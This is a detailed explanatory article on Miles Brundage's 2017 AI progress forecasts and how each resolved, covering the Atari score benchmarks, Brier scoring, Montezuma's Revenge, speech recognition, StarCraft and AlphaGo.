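# Miles Brundage's AI forecasts of 2017 and how they turned out

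## The post and the measures it relies on

On 4 January 2017, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage published the blog post "My AI Forecasts: Past, Present, and Future". It reviews predictions he had made since 2013 and adds thirteen new ones, each with a probability between 50% and 95%. Most were due by the end of the year. Exactly a year later, Brundage (2018) graded them in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* and calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, of 0.22. A perfect forecaster gets 0, and someone who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25.

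When he wrote the post, Brundage was a policy research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford that had hired him in 2016. The institute's *Annual Review 2016* mentions his game-theoretic model of openness in AI development and his meetings with European Commission officials. He was also still a doctoral student at Arizona State University, in a programme on the social side of science and technology (ASU News, *ASU student explores new frontiers of artificial intelligence*, February 2017). His training was in policy, though he had taken a few AI classes. He had a first degree in political science and had worked for two years at ARPA-E, the US government's energy research agency. He moved to OpenAI in 2018 and stayed until 2024.

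Brundage wrote the post to collect all his forecasts in one place, keep himself "honest/accountable", learn from the record so far, and encourage other people to do the same. These reasons grew out of an earlier interest in how predictable AI progress is. He deliberately kept to short horizons because checking forecasts within a year would show him fairly soon whether to trust his own judgement. He also thought short-term forecasts were more likely to be right.

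Brundage had already argued in an academic paper, *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), that people who disagreed about the pace of AI rarely stated their theories in enough detail for anyone to test them. He called for models that treat hardware, algorithms and human effort as separate inputs. He also drew on earlier research on technology forecasting, which had found that short-term forecasts generally do better than long-term ones, quantitative forecasts better than qualitative ones, and forecasts from models better than intuition.

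### The three posts

The main post has three parts, which match its title. The "past" part deals mostly with Atari video games. In April 2016, Brundage had drawn lines through published scores on these games and extended them to forecast later scores. This method, called trend extrapolation, can also use curves. He put his other old predictions in a supplement dated 3 January 2017, a day before the main post. Their subjects range from a robotics contest in 2013 to the future speed of neural network training.

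The "present" part contains the thirteen new forecasts. Five concern Atari games, one concerns Labyrinth (a set of 3D tasks that the AI company DeepMind used for testing), one concerns the board game Go, and two concern the strategy game StarCraft. The rest cover speech recognition, transfer learning (reusing what a system learned on one task to help with another) and the continued absence of human-level AI. Brundage said he had thought about some of the forecasts a lot, while others he "just came up with in a few minutes". The "future" part sets out how he or others could forecast better.

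In his review of 4 January 2018, Brundage went through the new forecasts one at a time, explaining what he had meant, what had happened, and how he reached his resolution, the decision on whether the forecast came true. He made these decisions himself, but asked Marc Bellemare, a specialist in Atari-playing AI, and Sebastian Ruder, a specialist in transfer learning, for help in their areas.

### The search for old predictions

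Brundage had made most of his earlier predictions on Twitter, in passing, and had forgotten many of them. To find them, he downloaded all his tweets and searched for words beginning with "forecast", "predict", "extrapolat" or "expect", and for "state of the art" and its abbreviation "SOTA". He left out tweets he found extremely vague or uninteresting.

A search like this can miss tweets in which he simply said that something would happen, and it doesn't cover anything he wrote elsewhere. Brundage conceded both gaps but thought he had caught the vast majority of his predictions. There is some reason to doubt this, because several of the tweets he quoted in the supplement contain none of his search terms. In one he wrote "My money is on IHMC", about a team in the robotics contest; in another he wrote that DeepMind would probably demonstrate "some sort of mind blowing learning thing" in 2015.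 He must have found these some other way, perhaps by reading the tweets near his search results, and we can't know how many similar ones he missed. Brundage also decided for himself which predictions were interesting enough to include and how well each had done. The list is a fair sample of the kind of thing he used to predict, but a hit rate calculated from it would be a poor measure of his accuracy.

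Another weakness of the old predictions is that almost none stated a probability. The exception was the March 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Brundage gave AlphaGo a 65% chance of winning, and put 90% on whoever won taking the five-game match 4–1 or 5–0. Elsewhere he used phrases such as "I expect" or "my bet", which could mean 55% or 95%. He noted that to score such predictions he would have to assign probabilities after the fact, and suggested that other people might do it for him to reduce the bias. The new forecasts avoided this problem by stating confidence levels.

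### The Atari benchmark

Brundage's most quantitative forecasts were about Atari games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) had turned the games of the Atari 2600, a 1977 home console, into a test for AI. The software runs a game in an emulator, passes the screen image and the score to a learning program, and lets the program choose among the joystick's 18 actions. The test was meant to measure general competence, and the console offered hundreds of different games. Because commercial designers had made the games for people, a researcher could not shape the test, even unconsciously, to suit a favourite method.

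An Atari score in Brundage's forecasts measures a learning method rather than a single trained player. Researchers train a separate copy of the same untrained system on each of roughly 49 to 57 games. They have to use the same settings for every game, such as the learning rate, which controls how strongly each new experience changes the system. Some researchers tune the settings for each game, which raises the scores and makes them hard to compare with scores obtained without it.

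Raw points from different games mean nothing side by side, so researchers rescale them. The human-normalised score sets random play at 0% and a professional human game tester at 100%:

human-normalised score = 100% × (system's points − random points) / (tester's points − random points)

DeepMind published the tester's results in 2015, and researchers still use them. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), for example, lists them game by game. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, random play earns 1.7 points and the tester earned 30.5. A system that earns 16.1 points is halfway between the two, at 50%, and one that earns 300 reaches about 1,036%. In the detective game Private Eye, random play earns 24.9 points and the tester earned 69,571.3, so 300 points is about 0.4%.

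The human end of this scale is set by one professional's scores under test conditions. Bellemare and colleagues had been wary of human reference scores, since people often play without trying to get the most points and use knowledge of the world that a program lacks. Later researchers objected that the tester's scores were too low a bar, and *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) measures systems against record human scores instead. A result above 100% in Brundage's forecasts therefore means that a system outscored a competent professional, who may have been far from the best human player.

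With fifty or so percentages per method, researchers need some way to sum them up. The mean Atari score is their average. The median Atari score is the middle value once they stand in order. The two can differ enormously, as five invented games show:

| Invented game | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Game 2 | 60% | 60% |
| Game 3 | 110% | 110% |
| Game 4 | 150% | 150% |
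| Game 5 | 160% | 4,160% |
| **Median** | **110%** | **110%** |
| **Mean** | **100%** | **900%** |

The methods play four games equally well, but Method B scores far more points in the fifth, which multiplies its mean by nine and leaves its median unchanged. A single game can distort the mean in real comparisons too. When Bellemare and colleagues averaged the scores of five learning methods, one looked far better than the rest, entirely because of the space shooter Zaxxon. According to Brundage, by early 2016 the best mean was around 600%, while the median was "well above 100%".

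For this reason he considered the median arguably the more meaningful figure, though it too can hide large differences. If Method A improved from 20% to 100% on Game 1, its worst game, the median would still be 110%. *The Reactor* (2017), a paper on a new Atari-playing system, cites Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game that early systems could hardly play. A system that scores nothing there and one that scores 2,500 points count the same towards the median, because both are below human level. The paper is just as critical of the mean, because about ten games that yield very high scores typically account for more than half of the differences between methods. Researchers now tend to report several summaries together. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) gives the median, the mean and the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores.

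Brundage forecast both the median score, which reflects performance on ordinary games, and the mean, which depends heavily on how high a few extreme scores are.

### The Brier score and calibration

A forecaster who gives an event a 60% chance should be penalized less if it doesn't happen than one who gives it 95%. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, does this by taking the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

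If a forecaster gives one event an 80% chance and it happens, and gives another a 60% chance and it does not, the squared errors are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. The Brier score is their average, 0.20, and lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50% offers no information and scores 0.25 whatever happens. Confident mistakes are penalized heavily, since a 95% forecast has a squared error of 0.0025 if the event happens and 0.9025 if it does not.

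Squaring also removes any advantage in exaggerating. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p but states q, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 70% come true. A lower Brier score does not always mean better calibration, although a Wikipedia passage that Brundage quoted in the review says it does. A forecaster who gives ten events 60% each and sees six of them happen is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. A second forecaster who gives ten other events 90% each and sees eight happen is overconfident but has a better Brier score, 0.17, because the score also improves when forecasters move away from 50% in the right direction. The score also depends on the questions,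 since anybody can safely give high probabilities on easy ones.

### Proposals for better forecasting

Brundage called his own forecasts "relatively weak and shoddy" compared with what he thought possible, and he ended the post with a list of ways to improve them. He had made his Atari forecasts by extending lines on a graph by eye, and he wanted to replace that judgement with error bars. Following work by Doyne Farmer and François Lafond on the predictability of technological change, he suggested basing the width of the error bars on how much past rates of progress had varied and how many data points were available. A technology that had improved unevenly, or had only a short record, would get wider error bars.

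He also wanted forecasts for more tasks. His first candidate was continuous control, in which a system moves a simulated robot's joints smoothly instead of choosing among a few joystick actions. It already had plenty of published results, and he thought progress there could give early warning of economic effects in manufacturing and services. He was less sure about language tasks, which he knew less well.

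Almost all of his forecasts were technical, but he thought the social effects of AI were equally ripe for forecasting. He suggested forecasting how fast companies adopt AI, how many jobs it displaces, how large datasets grow and how laboratories and countries compare. The adoption forecasts he knew of came from firms such as Forrester Research, in $500 reports he could not afford, so he could not check their methods. He proposed free alternatives that experts could vet or a crowd could produce. He also wanted forecasters to ask how much progress a given amount of research effort produces, as economists were doing for other technologies, since a steady trend may depend on inputs that are growing too fast to continue at that pace forever.

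Some of the data collection went ahead when Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a public record of AI benchmark results. Their *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* credits a collection by Brundage and Jack Clark as one of its sources. The modelling moved more slowly. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda that cites Brundage's 2015 paper, calls modelling AI progress an ambitious goal that few people had attempted, and the examples it lists are mostly simple extrapolations.

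## Forecasts that extended past benchmark scores

Five of Brundage's 2017 forecasts extrapolated from published game scores, a method he had first tried in 2016. Three were about the best Atari scores, one was about how quickly systems learn Atari games, and one was about Labyrinth. Brundage judged all five true, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### The 2016 forecast

On 23 April 2016, Brundage tweeted a graph of the best mean and median Atari scores, with a straight line and an exponential curve extending each trend. On 19 May, he estimated that if progress was "fairly predictable", the best median would be around 190–250% by the end of the year. He simply assumed that it would fall between the line and the curve.

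The tweet specified "no-op" starts, in which the system does nothing for a random number of moves, up to 30, and then plays. The other way to begin a test game is a human start, in which the system takes over a game that a human expert has already begun. Scores are usually lower with human starts because the system may never have encountered such a position in training.

In January 2017, Brundage judged the forecast "fairly accurate", citing two papers that DeepMind had submitted to a machine learning conference, with scores roughly at the bottom and top of his range. The higher score must be from UNREAL, a system that practises side tasks, such as predicting the next reward, while it learns to play. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) reported a median of 250% for UNREAL. The lower score is probably from PGQL, a hybrid of two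 standard learning methods, because Brundage used PGQL's mean score elsewhere in the post. *Combining policy gradient and Q-learning* (O'Donoghue, Munos and colleagues, 2016) gave PGQL's median as 145.6%, 44 points below the bottom of his range.

The forecast therefore depends on UNREAL, whose score came from per-game tuning. Jaderberg and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings on each game and averaged the best three results. O'Donoghue and colleagues used the same settings for every game, but reported the best of five runs on each.

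Brundage applied a stricter standard in his 2018 review. He put the best score of 2016 at about 150%, or about 250% with per-game tuning, and left UNREAL out when he compared 2017 systems with earlier ones. By that standard, the 2016 forecast was a miss. His 150% is a little low, but the forecast is still a miss when the figure is corrected. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) lists a median of 172% for Prioritized Dueling, a system from *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015). The 2015 paper first appeared five months before Brundage made his forecast, so the best untuned score may not have risen at all during the rest of 2016.

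Counting tuned systems doesn't make the forecast correct either. Horgan and colleagues list UNREAL at 250% from human starts and 331% from no-op starts, the condition in the tweet. The best no-op median was therefore 172% without tuned systems, which is below the forecast range, or 331% with them, which is above it. Brundage's verdict was reasonable given the 250% figure he used, but the later figures don't support it.

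### The 2017 score forecasts

UNREAL also shaped the new forecasts. Brundage reasoned that only the highest reported score mattered, and he took UNREAL's 250% as a sign that medians might be growing exponentially. He gave an 80% chance that the best median at the end of 2017 would be between 300% and 500%, which allowed for linear or moderate exponential growth. He gave a 60% chance that it would be between 400% and 500%, which would require exponential growth.

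He had not forecast the mean in 2016, and his curve for it had proved too slow. PGQL's mean was already 877%. He gave a 60% chance that the mean would be between 1,500% and 4,000%, and said the range was wide because he was unsure of the growth rate.

Both median forecasts came true when DeepMind's Ape-X scored 434%. Horgan and colleagues ran 360 copies of each game at once, each on its own processor core with a player that tried random moves at a different rate. The players sent their experiences to a shared memory, ranked by how much they differed from the system's predictions. A single learner on a graphics processor (GPU) trained more often on the experiences that differed most and regularly updated the players.

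The best comparison is DeepMind's *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, October 2017). It combined six known improvements to DQN, DeepMind's original Atari system, and trained the result on one GPU. In the table, frames are single screen images and measure how much play a system learned from.

| | Rainbow | Ape-X |
|---|---|---|
| Median, no-op starts | 223% | 434% |
| Median, human starts | 153% | 358% |
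| Frames per game | 200 million | 22.8 billion |
| Hardware per game | 1 GPU | 376 processor cores, 1 GPU |
| Training time | 10 days | 5 days |

At the console's 60 frames a second, Rainbow trained on the equivalent of about 39 days of continuous play per game, and Ape-X on about 12 years.

Whether both forecasts came true also depends on the starting condition, which they don't specify. No-op starts are the natural reading, since Brundage had specified them in 2016, and both forecasts came true on that reading. From human starts, Ape-X's 358% would make the 300–500% forecast true but the 400–500% forecast false.

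Marc Bellemare, the Atari specialist who helped with the review, had a more serious objection. He agreed that Ape-X had the best results, but it had used far more computing power than earlier systems. He thought comparing it with them was "more measuring the availability of resources to AI researchers" than progress in AI technology. Comparing systems "compute-for-compute", he thought all three score forecasts had failed. He did see some value in getting these methods to work on large distributed systems.

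Brundage accepted the point but kept his verdicts, because his forecasts had set no limit on compute. He warned that without this caveat readers might overestimate how much progress had occurred. Rainbow, at 223%, was the closest he knew of among systems with resources similar to those of 2016. He guessed that a longer run or a few more improvements might have taken it past 300%.

Brundage was right about the wording, but the result is weaker evidence for trend extrapolation than it looks. The earlier systems for which Horgan and colleagues give a frame count all used 200 to 250 million frames per game, and Ape-X used about a hundred times as many. Brundage had extended a trend from systems with roughly constant amounts of experience, and the score landed in his range after DeepMind greatly increased that amount. One can reply that forecasts of technology normally include whatever resources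 people decide to use, but he could not have predicted from his graph that the amount of experience would jump in 2017.

The evidence for the mean forecast is worse. As an example of a mean above 1,500%, Brundage linked to *Noisy Networks for Exploration* (Fortunato, Azar and colleagues, June 2017), which added adjustable random noise to existing systems to make them explore more. The paper reported a mean of 1,908% for a noisy version of Dueling, a close relative of Prioritized Dueling, and 2,102% for Dueling without the noise. The highest score therefore came from the older method, which the paper included only for comparison. Brundage noted that these systems had used 300 million frames, somewhat more than usual.

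In a later version of the paper, Fortunato and colleagues reported scores of 633% and 524% for the same two systems, far outside his range. That version cut games off after 30 minutes. If the earlier games ran longer, that could account for much of the difference between the two versions' scores, since a system that rarely loses can keep collecting points. Brundage also argued that some recent systems must have had very high mean scores that nobody had reported. Ape-X, with a median of 434%, is the obvious candidate, so the forecast was probably correct, but the paper he cited is poor evidence for it.

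### Learning Atari games from less data

Brundage also gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2017 some system would match A3C's Atari score with 5% of its data. A3C is a DeepMind system from 2016 that learns from many copies of a game in parallel. He reasoned that UNREAL already learned about ten times faster than A3C, and that a further doubling seemed a cautious guess after one paper had produced such a large jump. But Jaderberg and colleagues had measured UNREAL's speed-up on Labyrinth, not on Atari.

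To check the forecast, Brundage looked at a graph of Rainbow's median score during training. He assumed that A3C had used 200 million frames and judged that Rainbow was already above A3C's final score at 10 million. Bellemare assumed that A3C had used 320 million frames and thought Rainbow fell just short because it needed about 7–8% of A3C's data. Bellemare then compared A3C's published mean score with a graph in the UNREAL paper, estimated that A3C had used about 1 billion frames, and changed his answer to yes.

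| Frames A3C used | Source of the figure | 5% of that | Rainbow's median at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | O'Donoghue and colleagues | 10 million | about 70% |
| 320 million | Fortunato and colleagues | 16 million | not reported |
| 1 billion | Bellemare's estimate | 50 million | above the final score of every earlier system compared |

*Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021) estimates the 70% from the published curves. Hessel and colleagues suggest a slightly higher figure, since they report that Rainbow matched DQN's final score of 79% after 7 million frames. They also report that it passed the best of the earlier systems within 44 million frames, so the forecast is clearly true if A3C used a billion.

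At 10 million frames, the answer depends on A3C's own score, which also varies between papers. Hessel and colleagues quote a median of 116% from human starts, O'Donoghue and colleagues measured 107% from random starts, and Fortunato and colleagues give 93% in one version of their paper and 80% in another. Rainbow had reached only the lowest of these scores, at best. With 320 million frames, Bellemare's 7–8% means Rainbow needed about 22 to 26 million frames, which is over the limit of 16 million.

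So the forecast probably failed on either published frame count, and came true only on Bellemare's estimate. His figure isn't absurd, since it implies about 180 frames a second on each of A3C's 16 processor cores over four days of training, and Ape-X reached 139 per core. But Volodymyr Mnih, who led the work on A3C, co-authored both papers that give lower figures. Those two papers also differ from each other, which shows how hard it was to check a forecast like this from the published record. If the deadline had been 2021, there would have been no dispute, because *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* reports a median of 206% after 10 million frames, on 53 games.

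### Labyrinth

Jaderberg and colleagues tested UNREAL on 13 of Labyrinth's 3D tasks. In some the player collects fruit, in others it finds its way through mazes, and in two it plays laser tag against computer opponents. UNREAL's mean score was 87% of human performance and its median was 92%, compared with 54% and 45% for A3C. Brundage gave a 60% chance that the mean and median would both pass 120% by the end of 2017. He was less confident in this forecast than in some of his Atari ones because he knew Labyrinth less well.

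The best results he found came from a DeepMind paper that combined UNREAL with Population-Based Training, in which many copies of a system train side by side and the weaker ones are given the settings of the stronger ones, with small changes. The paper covered 15 tasks. Brundage removed the two that the UNREAL paper had not used and calculated a mean of 165% and a median of 133.5% for the other 13.

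Brundage had a good reason to leave out two tasks, although doing so after seeing the results can be a way to rescue a forecast. His forecast was about the tasks DeepMind had "historically used", and those two were not in wide use when he made it. Including them would not have changed the outcome for the mean, which would be 143% across all 15 tasks even if the system had scored zero on both. The median is less secure, since two low scores would move it down one place in the ranked list.

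Tuning is less of a problem here than it was for Atari. Jaderberg and colleagues had also tried 50 combinations of settings on each Labyrinth task, so Brundage was comparing two tuned results. This forecast is the easiest of the five to count as correct.

### Atari scores after 2017

The best reported median score grew by 74% in a year, from UNREAL's 250% to Ape-X's 434%. At that rate, it would have reached about 750% at the end of 2018, 1,300% at the end of 2019 and 2,300% at the end of 2020. Adding the same 184 percentage points each year instead gives roughly 620%, 800% and 990%.

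The record kept up with the exponential curve for two years and then fell behind. In November 2019 DeepMind introduced MuZero, which learns a model of each game and uses it to plan ahead. Trained on about 20 billion frames per game, it reached a median of around 2,040%, far above the curve. The record was still around that level at the end of 2020, somewhat short of the curve's 2,300%.

Scores from a fixed amount of experience were lower but grew about as fast. With 200 million frames per game, MuZero Reanalyze, a version of MuZero, had a median of 731%, against 431% for LASER, another recent system, and 231% for Rainbow (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019)). The median rose by about 80% a year between Rainbow and MuZero Reanalyze. By this measure, Brundage's growth rate was about right, but the median reached his forecast of 300% up to two years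 late. However, systems trained on the same number of frames did not use the same amount of compute, because planning takes extra processing at every move.

Growth then slowed. With the same number of frames, an improved MuZero reached 1,006% in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021), and *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) gives 830% for a different system, Dreamer. Brundage had expected scores to level off eventually, because a test game lasts a fixed time. Some games also have a maximum score. In Boxing the maximum is 100 points and the human tester scored 12, so no system can get much above 830%. Dueling had already reached 827% in that game in 2015.

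In March 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first system to beat the human baseline on all 57 games, including Montezuma's Revenge. It did not raise the highest median score to date, which hardly depends on a system's worst games. The human baseline is also modest. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* reports that Rainbow's median measured against record human scores is only 4.2%, and that Rainbow beats the record in just two games.

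## Forecasts from expert opinion and personal judgement

Brundage's other forecasts relied on what experts told him, how much attention a field was getting, or his own impressions. His earlier predictions of this kind on Twitter had mixed results. In June 2013, he picked three teams to do well in the first round of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by a US defence research agency. One of them, the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), beat 27 other teams, and another came fifth. He kept backing IHMC, which finished second in the next round and again in the 2015 final. He took little credit for this, because he had once interned there and had seen how much effort the team was putting in.

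Brundage did worse at guessing what DeepMind would work on. In January 2015, he expected it to move on to progressively newer video games and, by 2016, to have mastered many hard games from around 2000. Instead, DeepMind kept publishing results on Atari games, built new test environments such as Labyrinth, and took on the board game Go. Brundage called this forecast "misguided and vague", although five days after making it he had tweeted that DeepMind would probably make big progress on Go.

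Brundage had more evidence for his 65% forecast that AlphaGo would beat Lee Sedol. In a blog post before the match, he plotted AlphaGo's playing strength against the number of graphics processors it used. He extended the trend to allow for the longer thinking time in the match, and found that extra computing alone might bring the program up to Lee's level. AlphaGo won 4–1. Brundage again took little credit, since many people had expected that result and he hadn't been very confident.

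### Montezuma's Revenge

In January 2017, Brundage gave a 70% chance that some system would score over 120% of the human level on Montezuma's Revenge by the end of the year. The game was notoriously hard for AI. Its first level has 24 rooms full of traps, and the rewards can be hundreds of moves apart, so a system that learns only from its score has almost nothing to learn from. But Brundage pointed out that some scores were already close to 75% of the human level, which was DeepMind's looser threshold for "human-level" play.

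Those scores came from Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*. They gave their system a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens. A statistical model estimated N, the number of times the system had seen a similar screen, and the bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01). It was 0.5 for a new screen and about 0.005 after a hundred visits. The system learned to get through 15 rooms, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points.

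| | Points | Share of human score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's "human-level" threshold | 3,565 | 75% |
| Best earlier average, 2016 | 3,700 | 78% |
| Human tester | 4,753 | 100% |
| Brundage's forecast | over 5,704 | over 120% |
| Best single run, 2016 | 6,600 | 139% |
| Random network distillation, average, October 2018 | 8,152 | 172% |

Brundage hadn't said in his forecast whether one good run was enough. He decided that it wasn't, because researchers normally report averages and nobody could reproduce the 6,600 points reliably. He found no other system that passed 120% in 2017, so he marked the forecast false. This was clearly the right decision, because the run dated from June 2016 and counting it would have made the forecast true seven months before he made it.

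The first system to pass the mark on average without copying human players came in October 2018, ten months late. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used a simpler way to detect unfamiliar screens. They trained one neural network to predict the output of another, whose settings were random and fixed. The predictions were good for screens like those the system had already seen and poor for new ones, so the size of the error could serve as the bonus. The system trained on about 2 billion frames, roughly 20 times as many as the best run of 2016 had needed to reach 6,600 points.

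Earlier in 2018, other groups had matched or beaten human experts by training systems on demonstrations of human play, which Brundage's wording allowed. But the game normally responds the same way to the same moves, so those systems could have memorised a winning sequence. Burda and colleagues prevented this by making the game repeat some moves at random. Their results still varied a lot between runs, partly because of early choices such as whether to go left or right from the first room. Their system seldom finished the first level, which requires the player to save two keys for the last two doors. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) still used the game to compare exploration methods.

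### Transfer learning

Brundage also gave a 70% chance that "something really impressive" would happen in transfer learning in 2017. He said any one of these would be enough to show it: a paper in *Science* or *Nature*, a keynote talk at a major machine learning conference, widespread coverage in the technology press, or agreement from seven out of ten experts chosen by someone else. He gave a 60% chance that one of two recent techniques, progressive neural networks or elastic weight consolidation, would help. The first keeps what a system has learned in a frozen network and connects a new network to it. The second lets a single network learn new tasks while protecting the connections that matter most for old ones.

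To resolve the forecast, Brundage asked Sebastian Ruder, then a doctoral student, for his opinion. Ruder thought most experts would agree that there had been significant progress but would struggle to agree on any particular achievement. He suggested marking the forecast as a failure, and Brundage did. Brundage also excluded the forecast about the two techniques from his score, because it depended on the main forecast coming true.

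Ruder was estimating what other experts would say, so nobody ran the seven-out-of-ten test. The other criteria leave more room for argument. In January 2017, *Nature* published a paper on a Stanford system that classified skin cancers about as accurately as dermatologists. The researchers used transfer learning. They took a network trained on over a million ordinary photographs and retrained it on about 130,000 images of skin disease. The press covered the system widely, and a generous judge could have counted it, although the medical result was more impressive than the method, which was already standard in image recognition.

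The breakthrough in language began two weeks after the review, when Ruder and Jeremy Howard published ULMFiT, a method for training a network to predict the next word in a large collection of text and then adapting it to tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. With 100 labelled examples, it could match a system trained from scratch on 100 times as many. OpenAI's first GPT model followed in June 2018 and Google's BERT in October, and both set records on a wide range of language tasks. Pretraining on text soon became the normal way to build language systems. If Brundage's forecast had covered another year, it would have been easy to mark as true, although neither of the techniques he had named produced the change.

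### Speech recognition

Brundage gave a 60% chance that speech recognition would be "essentially solved" by the end of 2017. He meant that systems would beat the average person on most recognised benchmarks, for example on seven out of ten suggested by experts. He later admitted that he knew little about the subject and had relied too heavily on one expert's optimism from around mid-2016. Microsoft provided some evidence for that optimism in October 2016, when it reported that its system had matched professional transcribers on a standard set of recorded telephone conversations.

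Brundage marked the forecast false because no leading laboratory claimed to have solved the problem and because a recent blog post argued that accents, background noise and overlapping speakers still caused trouble. *Robodamus*, Chace's review of another set of forecasts for 2017, likewise found that speech recognition in noisy places was below human standards.

These are good reasons to reject "essentially solved", but they don't quite settle the forecast as Brundage had defined it, because a system could beat people on seven of ten benchmarks and still do badly in a noisy room. He knew of additional benchmarks on which researchers had claimed superhuman results in 2017, but he never asked experts for the ten his test required. The forecast was probably false by that test too.

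He suspected that the main obstacle was data. The largest training sets he knew of had about 20,000 hours of transcribed speech, and he guessed that a few hundred thousand might be needed. This turned out to be a good guess. In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, which it had trained on 680,000 hours of audio and which it said approached human accuracy and robustness in English.

People still disagreed about whether that was enough. Levermore (2023) scored forecasts that AI experts made in 2016, including one about transcribing speech as well as a human. In the discussion of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, one participant planned to mark this as not yet achieved, while another thought AI transcribed better than a typical person but not as well as the best transcribers.

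By 2025, the accuracy of speech recognition depended mostly on the kind of speech. NVIDIA's Canary-Qwen, one of the most accurate open models that year, got under 2% of words wrong on clear audiobook recordings, where human transcribers in an earlier Baidu study had got nearly 6% wrong. On recordings of meetings, its error rate was about 10%. Brundage's benchmark test would be much easier to pass today than in 2017, but the difficulties that led him to mark the forecast false remained.

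### Deep learning in StarCraft tournaments

StarCraft is a real-time strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies without seeing everything their opponent does. Researchers hold an annual competition between programs that play it. These programs had made little use of deep learning, which relies on neural networks with many layers. But early results from researchers in Alberta suggested that it could help, and Brundage gave a 60% chance that at least one of the top three programs in the 2017 competition would use it.

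The fourth-place program did use deep learning. Brundage could have argued that this was good enough, because he had called the forecast "StarCraft progress via deep learning" and hadn't said whether a top-three finish was required. Deep learning had also done well that year on smaller parts of the game, such as individual battles. He marked the forecast false anyway, to avoid favouring himself. In the 2018 competition, Facebook's CherryPi came second with the help of a neural network that chose between strategies, so this forecast too was about a year early.

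### AlphaGo and human-level AI

The two most confident of these forecasts were correct. Brundage was 90% sure that no human would ever win a five-game match against a program very similar to the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, running on similar hardware. In May 2017 a fairly similar version beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0. In his review, Brundage said the forecast looked like a "freebie" in retrospect, but might not have seemed so in January because Lee had won one game.

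Brundage was right to expect AlphaGo to win, but the wording made his forecast hard to resolve. The match with Ke Jie had three games, not five, and no result from 2017 could show that a human would *never* win. DeepMind then retired AlphaGo from competition, so nobody could try again. Later events suggest that "never" was riskier than it seemed. In 2023, the American amateur Kellin Pelrine won 14 out of 15 games against KataGo, a newer and stronger program, with a strategy that researchers had found by training another program to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. Nobody knows whether this strategy would have worked against the 2016 AlphaGo.

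Brundage was also 95% sure there would be no broadly human-level AI by the end of 2017. He expected no head of a major laboratory to claim to have built it, and he expected systems to still lack common sense and fluent, all-purpose language. He called the forecast another freebie and said he included it partly to have a range of confidence levels.

### The StarCraft bet

In his remaining forecast, which had a later deadline, Brundage gave a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. He thought deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error, might be enough when combined with better hardware and more research effort, but that the problem might require a major breakthrough. He admitted he had chosen the forecast partly because it was more interesting than some of the others. He also said he didn't know how best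 to measure success, since such a match could take many forms.

On the day he published it, a Twitter user called ArtirKel, who writes the blog *Nintil*, bet against him. Nintil's *A list of all my bets* lists a $100 stake and a settlement date of 15 May 2019. The two had allowed several months after the deadline in case a match played in 2018 became public only later.

On 3 November 2018, someone asked DeepMind's Oriol Vinyals whether people could play against the company's StarCraft system that day, and he replied that it was still a bit early. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) describes what followed. On 12 December, the system, AlphaStar, won five games in a row against a professional known as TLO. A week later it won five in a row against MaNa, a higher-ranked player. DeepMind kept both results secret until it announced them in a live broadcast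 on 24 January 2019. MaNa then beat a different version of AlphaStar during the broadcast.

The win over TLO is weak evidence because he wasn't playing at his usual level. StarCraft players choose one of three races, each with its own units. TLO normally plays Zerg, but he had to play Protoss, which he had practised for only about a hundred games. Synced (2019) reported that he told a commentator his Protoss was "not pro level". MaNa specialises in Protoss, so the match against him is the better test.

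People also disputed whether AlphaStar had an unfair advantage. In its ten wins, it could see the whole map at once, apart from areas hidden from both players, while human players have to move a camera. The version that lost to MaNa had a similar camera restriction, but it had also received only half as much training.

Critics also complained about AlphaStar's speed. DeepMind had limited how many actions it could take, and in the second game against MaNa it averaged 180 a minute, compared with 270 for MaNa. Korzekwa found that these averages were misleading. MaNa was fastest early in the game, when he was mostly switching between groups of units without giving them orders. AlphaStar was fastest in battles, where each action was precise and useful. In every win over MaNa, it had a five-second burst of nearly 500 actions a minute or more. Professionals in other matches usually peaked at 200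 to 350 in combat. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but that this was harder to prove than many critics thought.

Some players were more impressed. TLO defended MaNa's performance, saying it was very difficult to face an opponent that played so differently from a human. He also called AlphaStar "unprecedented in gaming AI" in a tweet that Fortune (2019) quoted.

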